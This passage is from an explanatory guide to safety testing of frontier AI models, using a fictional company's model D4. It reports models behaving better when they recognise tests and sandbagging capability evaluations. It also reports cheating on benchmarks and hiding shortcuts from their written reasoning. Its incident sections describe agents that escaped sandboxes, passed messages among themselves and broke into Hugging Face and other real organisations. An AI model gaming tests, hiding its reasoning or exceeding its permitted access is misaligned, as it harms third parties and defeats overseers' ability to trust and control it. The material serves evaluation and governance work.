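Such a remark doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't believed it was in a test. To find out, Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through its tasks. When the researchers removed passages about being in a test, the share of runs with covert actions (forbidden steps that the model hides) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Together,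 these results are good evidence that o3 behaved better because it believed it was in a test. o3 is now an old model, but nothing suggests that newer ones are worse at spotting tests.

The bias can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an account of Google's 2026 tests, found that models sometimes behaved less safely when they recognised a test. Some concluded that they were being tested on their skill at deception and should try to pass. Removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenario reduced sabotage, so some of the bad behaviour may have been a response to a scenario that sounded like science fiction.

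Google responded by making its tests more like ordinary work. It gave models coding tasks in the real software that its alignment researchers use, without planting any weakness in it. The task itself offered a chance to tamper with a safeguard, but a model that was only doing its job would have had no reason to do so. Dunmore can do the same with its own software and its employees' past requests. This makes a test harder for a model to recognise, though the most capable models may still notice small differences.

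### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test of a dangerous ability might fail it on purpose. Apollo reports that frontier models have strategically underperformed on capability tests since late 2024. A developer can't rule this out by asking the model whether it did so.

One warning sign is a score below what guessing would produce. Suppose a multiple-choice test has 200 questions with four options each. Random guessing would get about 50 right, and rarely more than 12 above or below that. A model that got only 30 right could almost certainly identify many of the correct answers, because it would have to do so to avoid them. But this check would miss a model that deliberately got a believable score, such as 55%.

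Testers can also compare the score with results that the model had less reason or less ability to fake. D4's sixteen networks fell short of the trend from its earlier versions, which was a good reason to investigate. Another check is to train the model briefly on practice tasks. If its score jumps, the model probably had the ability already, since a few examples can't teach much. Dunmore's flat result in the last row is mildly reassuring for the same reason, but it isn't proof, because a model that could deceive its testers might also resist the training.

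Developers have begun to cover this subject separately in their safety documents. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes a sandbagging evaluation, and the weapons chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance. Appendix 3.2 of the Code also mentions sandbagging, so a company that signed the Code should expect the AI Office to ask how it checked for sandbagging.

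### Cheating to raise a score

Many models inflate their scores by taking forbidden shortcuts. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat a chess program far too strong for it. It never won a fair game, but it tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to do so in 36%.

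Cheating on hacking tests is more worrying, because developers and governments use those scores to judge how dangerous a model is. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on tasks in which they had to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did so, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the institute later asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time.

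*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much this can inflate a score. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 transcripts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. So 37% of the passes involved cheating, mostly by finding the answer instead of working it out. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating.

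Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of the logs from a popular hacking benchmark. The difference could reflect newer models, different tasks or a stricter definition, so a company has to read its own transcripts rather than correct its scores with someone else's figure. If two of D4's twenty-one successes had come from cheating, its corrected score would have been nineteen, one below the tier's threshold.

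Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but is not enough to prevent it. Dreadnode's strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. Some of the cheating moved from searching the web to searching the test's own computers.

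A tester should fix the holes in the test as well as the instructions. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, also suggests deliberately leaving some holes in. The benchmark contains planted shortcuts, and a program can detect each time a model uses one. Counting these uses doesn't depend on human reviewers or AI judges, who can both miss things, but the program can't count the use of shortcuts that nobody planted.

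A model's tendency to cheat can also do harm outside a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same article mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

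### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

The best public comparison of how often current models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which each model cheats. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios are spread over 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

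OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

Cheating rates differ widely among Google's models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer that switches to a cheaper model from the same supplier should therefore repeat its tests on the new model.

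Small gaps mean much less. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to justify choosing GPT-6.2 Astra over its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol. The figures also don't contradict the UK institute's, because Gray Swan tested other models on everyday tasks and counted careless damage as cheating. A low rate may partly reflect the model recognising the scenarios, although Gray Swan keeps them private to make that less likely.

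### What written reasoning reveals

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is often the easiest place to catch cheating. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, an automated monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

But the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. The same article describes an Anthropic experiment from that year, in which researchers put hints about the answers into a set of questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So although an admission of cheating in the reasoning is strong evidence, finding none is only weak evidence that the model was honest.

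Developers can make this worse by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's actual solutions rose by 26% over the same period. A tester who only counted mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, so the penalty very likely caused the drop. The run was small and didn't produce any model that Google sells,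 and other models might react less strongly. However, OpenAI's 2025 research found the same pattern. Penalising the reasoning reduced cheating somewhat, but the model stopped mentioning the cheating that remained.

Developers should therefore keep such penalties away from the model's reasoning and record any training run in which one affected it anyway. Without that record, later testers can't know how much to trust a transcript that shows no misbehavior.

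Some models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning without such an accident. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does unusually well on a benchmark that tests for this, and that nobody knew when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Dunmore should measure this ability in D4 before relying on D4's reasoning for anything important.

### Looking inside the model

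Testers who can't rely on what a model writes can examine what happens inside it. As a model produces each word, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called **activations**. A **probe** is a small program that learns to recognise patterns in them. For example, researchers might record the activations while the model reads obvious tests and real requests, then train a probe to tell the two apart.

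Anthropic used probes and a related tool on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo, Anthropic found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model recognized it was being tested without saying so, while the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 0.8%. A newer Anthropic tool, which translates activations into ordinary sentences, detected signs of this recognition in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned being tested.

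Researchers can also suppress the pattern a probe has found, so that the model treats a test more like real work. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Results with the pattern suppressed are probably a better guide to how the model behaves with customers.

These methods have serious weaknesses. A probe detects only what its training examples cover, and it may confuse the model's recognition of a test with something that often accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting. Nobody can directly check a model's unstated beliefs, so it is hard to say whether 6.5% or 16% is closer to the truth. Suppressing a pattern may also disrupt other parts of the model's processing and cause bad behaviour that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

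Apollo argues that evaluators should assume every result they get without examining a model's internals is affected by the model recognizing the test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it tests models for developers and wants deeper access to them, but the assumption seems right for tests of deception. It matters less for a weak model that scores far below a tier in chemistry, because testers have little reason to suspect it of hiding ability.

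A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see the model's activations and may get only a summary of its reasoning. The company can still write realistic tests and check the finished work instead of the model's description of it.

### Testing the safeguards

D4 has reached Dunmore's tier for cyber offence, so Dunmore can sell it only if its safeguards work. During elicitation, the testers measured what D4 could do with the safeguards off. They now switch the safeguards on, including the new filters that block requests for help with attacks, and try to get the same help anyway.

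Appendix 3.3 of the Code ties the depth of these tests to how much the company relies on the safeguards. If D4 were far too weak to help the gang, a brief check would be enough. As it is, Dunmore's whole case for release depends on the safeguards. The Code also requires testing under deliberate attack, and calls for testers to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective later.

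**Testers need to define the attacker.** Dunmore again starts with the ransom gang, which has ordinary skills, some money and perhaps a stolen customer account. A safeguard that stops this gang may not stop a professional intelligence service, so Dunmore needs a separate test for each attacker it claims to stop.

Dunmore decides how much effort testers will put in and writes it down before they start. It hires twelve outside red-teamers for 40 hours each and pays a bonus for every success. Testers who give up after an afternoon learn very little about what an attacker could do in a month.

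**Testers need to decide what counts as a failure.** Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon separates coverage, which is whether safeguards respond to the full range of dangerous requests, from robustness, which is whether they hold against people who try to defeat them. Dunmore needs both. It also has biologists or security experts judge how useful each answer would be, because a vague textbook paragraph is a much smaller failure than a working attack.

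**Testers can measure how often attacks succeed across millions of attempts.** In the tracker's newest public contest, held from 16 to 27 November, Gray Swan's 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Individual results varied widely around that average. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. A company that tests its safeguards with a dozen of its office staff could easily pick only people who would never get through. Dunmore should report the best attacker's results as well as the average.

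A rate per attempt also has to be turned into a chance of harm. Suppose D4's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, and Dunmore suspends a user after ten blocked ones. If the attempts are independent, a single user has about a 10% chance of getting through before the suspension. A gang with five accounts has about a 40% chance:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

People also learn from their failures, so the real chance may be higher. But if the attack has six steps and the safeguards monitor all of them, one useful answer won't get the gang through a whole network.

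**Testers should measure how often a filter blocks honest users.** A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score if they tested it only on harmful requests. The Code encourages developers to find methods that reduce a risk without unduly reducing the benefits, and gives the example of protecting against biological weapons while keeping a model useful for medicine. D4's customers include network security companies, so Dunmore tests the filters on a thousand of these companies' ordinary requests and counts how many they wrongly block.

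**Retesting.** Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training has nothing to do with safety, and a new tool may give users a route that the filters don't cover. Safeguards can also become less effective without any change by Dunmore, because attackers find and share new techniques. Dunmore therefore reruns the tests after each update and on a schedule. It reuses every successful attack in these tests, but also hires people to look for new ones, since its engineers will already have blocked the old ones.

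**A report should state what the result doesn't cover.** Dunmore's red-teamers worked in English and German for two weeks, using the version that vetted customers get. Its report should say that the tests didn't cover other languages, a dishonest employee with access to the filters, or a thief who copies the weights and runs D4 without filters. Dunmore has to rely on its security to stop such a thief, because no test of the filters can measure that risk.

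## How can dangerous abilities be tested without causing harm?

The changes that raised D4's score from sixteen networks to twenty-one made Dunmore's test more accurate but also more dangerous. If D4 had found a way out of the simulated networks, it would have reached the internet with good hacking tools and few safeguards. Several developers had accidents of this kind in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

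In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them in **sandboxes**, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that used its own internet connection to fetch software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test, and copied private data.

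The design of the test contributed to this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores, but they wrongly believed that the marking program would check how they had found the answer.

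The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances it had to stop them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the cyber test and advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the package service, and responders discover that agents had taken control of it |
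| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |

The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

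### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The same outside firm had built all the tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

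- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to a public store. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
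- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

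Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but a developer can't count on a model to stop by itself when isolation fails.

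Other developers have had similar accidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

### What went wrong in the process

Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked the connection before the tests began. OpenAI had checked its sandbox, but its models found previously unknown flaws in the package service attached to it. A check therefore has to cover everything the sandbox can reach.

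Anthropic's instructions made the misconfiguration more dangerous. If a model has been told that it has no internet access, it may mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends giving the model an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. The order still applies if the isolation fails. Anthropic also wants every prompt to specify the allowed targets and actions, which the prompts in the four incidents didn't do.

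Both companies were slow to notice their incidents. Anthropic found its first three in July, the earliest of which dated from April. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The victims therefore found out late. Anthropic contacted the first three organisations within days of finding the incidents, but the two it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything themselves. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began.

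### Controls before a test

Dunmore starts with a **hazard review**, a short written assessment of what a test could damage if something went wrong. The reviewers ask what the model could access, what dangerous material it might produce, and whether a safer test would answer the same question. They also check whether every task has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task within the test may look for a solution outside it.

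Dunmore needs hard tasks to measure its next model, so it shouldn't remove every task that no model has solved. A human expert first solves each of these tasks. The instructions also let D4 stop and report that a task seems broken.

A security engineer who didn't build the test then checks the isolation, because the test's builder may check only that the sandbox works as they expect. Just before each run, the engineer tries to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and the run can start only if the attempt fails.

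Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access. They tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds, and ideally they place the sandbox inside a second one. This is a good way to find flaws that people miss. A failed escape is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure than a successful one is that it has a flaw, because the model could fail on purpose.

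Dunmore blocks all network traffic except the connection to D4. It also gives each run its own credentials, which stop working when the run ends. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credentials for the package service, and the agents used them to build their first message board.

Some tests are realistic only with internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one cyber test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Dunmore should allow such access only after showing that it can detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets.

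### Controls during and after a test

Testers can monitor a model from outside the sandbox even when its safeguards are off. Dunmore's monitor is given the limits of the exercise and tracks D4's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to catch dangerous behaviour during a test. When Anthropic replayed its incidents to a new monitor that reads transcripts after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Dunmore adds a rule that any unapproved outside connection ends the run, however good D4's explanation sounds.

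Someone also needs **stop authority**, the power to halt a test without waiting for approval. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the package service, but let the test continue. Under its new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because wasting some computing time on a false alarm is less harmful than missing a real one, which can lead to another company losing its data.

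A test can leave dangerous material behind, such as working attacks, passwords or instructions for growing a pathogen. Dunmore keeps these in an encrypted store that few people can open, and wipes the sandbox after each run. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left, and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. If D4 finds an unknown flaw in someone's software, Dunmore reports it privately to the maker.

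Finally, Dunmore writes a plan for notifying outsiders, which names the person who makes the call and lists contacts at suppliers, regulators and the police. The plan has to cover unintended victims, such as the security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package. Mythos 5 had no information that the company existed until then.

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted many of these controls since July:

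| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard review | Reviews types of work separately before restarting them | Asks partners to confirm that tasks are solvable |
| Checking isolation | Is building tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly | Calls for a check before every cyber test |
| Network and credentials | Removed the shared credentials and restricts outside connections | Allows no internet access by default and keeps access keys outside the sandbox |
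| Live monitoring | Requires it for tests in which its strongest models use tools | Blocks escape attempts before they take effect |
| Stop authority | Uses the 30-minute rule and is clarifying who decides | Ends the task automatically and alerts a person |
| Dangerous outputs | Locked away the research model and reported the software flaws | Released one transcript and withheld others to protect victims |
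| Telling third parties | Is adding this decision to its incident plan | Has told those affected, but its rules for partners don't cover it |

Neither company says that the person who checks the isolation must be independent of the test's author. Dunmore should keep that rule anyway, because a misunderstanding between the people running a test caused all four of Anthropic's incidents.

### Serious incidents and near misses

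Controls will sometimes fail, so a company also needs to know what to report. Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model helped to cause:

| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
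| Someone's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The time runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A company has more time after a death than after a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading and other people need a warning.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days after resolving it, the company sends a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

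If these rules applied to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI first suspected its models on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. But the rules may not apply to a model that its developer never released. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. However, Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", so a company that has signed the Code would be wise to report such an incident anyway.

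A **near miss** is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly unnoticed. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so the case has no obvious reporting deadline, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI eventually sent the European Commission a report, though the Commission wouldn't say when. Outside researchers found the posts before OpenAI's monitoring did.

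The Code covers near misses mainly when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. Dunmore logs all of them, including attempts that its controls blocked, and the same small group reads every entry. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the crash in July each had only some of the information. The research group METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving and wants companies to track such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

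### What to log beforehand

Two or five days is too short to start collecting evidence. The Code warns that relevant information may already be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a company learns of an incident. For every test, Dunmore therefore records:

- the exact model version, instructions and settings;
- the full transcript, including the model's reasoning;
- all network traffic, and the credentials available to the model;
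- the result of the isolation check, and who did it;
- every alert, who saw it and what they decided.

It stores these records outside the sandbox, where an agent that takes control of the sandbox can't change them. Dunmore also keeps a register of where each test ran and what it could reach. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that had internet access. It later searched about 481 million to make sure it had found everything. The Code requires companies to keep their incident records for at least five years.

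American deadlines can be shorter. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit as New York but cuts it to 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. California's 24-hour limit covers an imminent risk of serious injury as well as death, according to the statute published by Counsel Stack. A company that operates in all these places should be able to send a basic report within a day.

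Dunmore can practise reporting serious incidents. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 that follows the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Twice a year, Dunmore invents an escape scenario, gives its staff one day to fill in the template from real logs, and fixes whatever prevented them from completing it.

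## Who should run the tests, and who should act on them?

One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July crash hadn't heard about it. A test result is only useful if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. At Dunmore, acting on D4's hacking score means postponing a launch that the sales team has already promised to customers.

### Four responsibilities

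Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice divides the management of severe risks into four jobs. The Code presumes that a company meets the measure if it assigns them roughly as Dunmore does:

| Responsibility | The work | Who does it at Dunmore | Version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | The board's risk committee | One board member |
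| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product, and managers under them | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and carry out risk assessments | The chief risk officer | At least one senior executive |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether these arrangements work | The head of internal audit, with outside help | The board reviews the arrangements itself from time to time |

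The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Suppose Dunmore put its head of product, whose bonus depends on launches, in charge of testing. She could distort the results without lying, by asking for a second run whenever D4 reached a risk tier and accepting the first run whenever it didn't. If D4 had an even chance of reaching the tier on each independent run, this would raise its chance of passing from 50% to 75%.

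The heads of research and product are still responsible for the risks, because they choose what to build. They could treat safety as somebody else's job if only the risk officer were responsible.

The version for smaller companies doesn't repeat the ban on combining the jobs. A start-up with four managers may be unable to keep the jobs separate. If so, it should give oversight to a board member who doesn't help run the company, since nobody else will be checking the managers.

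Companies that only modify or use models can separate responsibility for a system from approval of its tests at little cost. For example, a bank that retrains a model to detect fraud can make one manager responsible for the system and have someone from another department approve its tests.

### What the test team needs

Dunmore's testers report to the chief risk officer. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, a test team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a group of software engineers couldn't run the biology tests alone. The Code suggests three kinds of qualification:

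- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience;
- having designed a published test that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a relevant field.

These are only indications, and a skilled hacker without a degree could qualify.

Besides the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, testers may need its activations, its written reasoning and the raw scores it uses to pick each word. They also need the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results. This access makes theft easier, so Dunmore lets testers inspect D4's internals only on its own secure machines.

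Measure 8.2 makes the board responsible for ensuring that the people who manage risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testers and researchers use the same chips, so a long test run can delay the next model. Before training starts, Dunmore therefore reserves enough computing time to run D4's tests and repeat them.

### Is four weeks realistic?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses 2024 data to estimate that a developer's major releases are roughly 110 days apart. The Code's suggested minimum of four weeks is about a quarter of that. Four weeks fits the schedule if the model stops changing when the tests begin, but a late round of training can make the first results out of date.

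Anthropic found its own early testing schedule too tight. Its safety policy at first required tests every three months, according to the company's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). A 2024 review found that the latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

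Even good testers may raise a problem very late. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people could use the model to help create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards.

A fixed minimum testing period would protect testers from a launch date someone else chose. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one that applies before a company uses a model internally. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. The minimum might start at ten days and rise to ninety, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. Managers would gain nothing by rushing the tests, because finishing early wouldn't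 let the company use the model sooner.

Under a related rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to slow down AI that improves itself, and is half as long as the Code's testing period.

Amodei has proposed that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. They criticize the plan because they think this delay is too short. But their estimates also suggest that a company could give its testers four weeks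 without falling far behind.

### What internal audit adds

Dunmore's testers examine the model, while its internal auditors examine the company, including the testers. Auditors report directly to the board, as they do in banks and most large listed companies. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which they could work:

- A **model-level audit** checks whether the tests and safeguards are sound. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but costs the most and goes out of date fastest.
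- A **system-level audit** checks the controls around the model, such as access rights, monitoring and incident response.
- A **governance-level audit** checks whether the right people made decisions with the right information. It is the cheapest and stays valid longest.

Auditors who look only at governance can miss bad practice when the paperwork is good. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it failed to fix known software flaws, and hackers exploited them.

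Dunmore already has a strong test team, so it would probably learn most from audits of its systems. Such an audit at OpenAI, for example, could have revealed before the incident that the cyber tests were running without monitors.

Employees who audit their own company know it well and can work without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive material, and its judgement may suffer if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

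Dunmore chooses the shared arrangement. Its auditors can't review controls that they recently helped to design.

Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, which is too slow for a company whose models change every few months. But constant audits would take testers away from testing. Dunmore audits governance yearly, uses software to check access records daily, and orders a rapid review after any serious surprise. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, longer than D4's full assessment, so Dunmore can't rely on auditors to stop an unsafe launch and instead has them check that the people responsible for stopping one can do so.

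**What auditors need to see.** Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

| Information | Examples | What auditors can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documents | Whether the design of a control makes sense |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
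| Technical | Logs, test results, model weights | Whether the technical controls work |

The kinds of access that reveal more are generally also more sensitive. An auditor can sometimes do the work without the most dangerous material. Without access to the model's weights, for example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing one of its open models. If a company refuses access that an auditor needs, the auditor should report that the assurance is limited.

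### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

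The committee has used this power. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had delayed model releases. The group calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI is trying to do its job. That is fair, but it is better evidence than an unused written power. The OpenAI Foundation has also added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and the board's chair expects him to strengthen the committee's work.

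European oversight is formally separate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives it to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU. They could presumably hold back a European launch, but the framework doesn't explain how they could influence what the parent company builds.

In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This isn't necessarily harmful, but if the people who monitor risk now answer to the heads of research or product, OpenAI has lost the separation the Code calls for.

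Anthropic relies partly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint members of the company's board. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must also both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on a marginal-risk argument, such as one that cites a rival's release.

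More companies may soon have bodies like these, since the White House accord calls for an internal safety team and an independent board committee.

### When a result would delay a release

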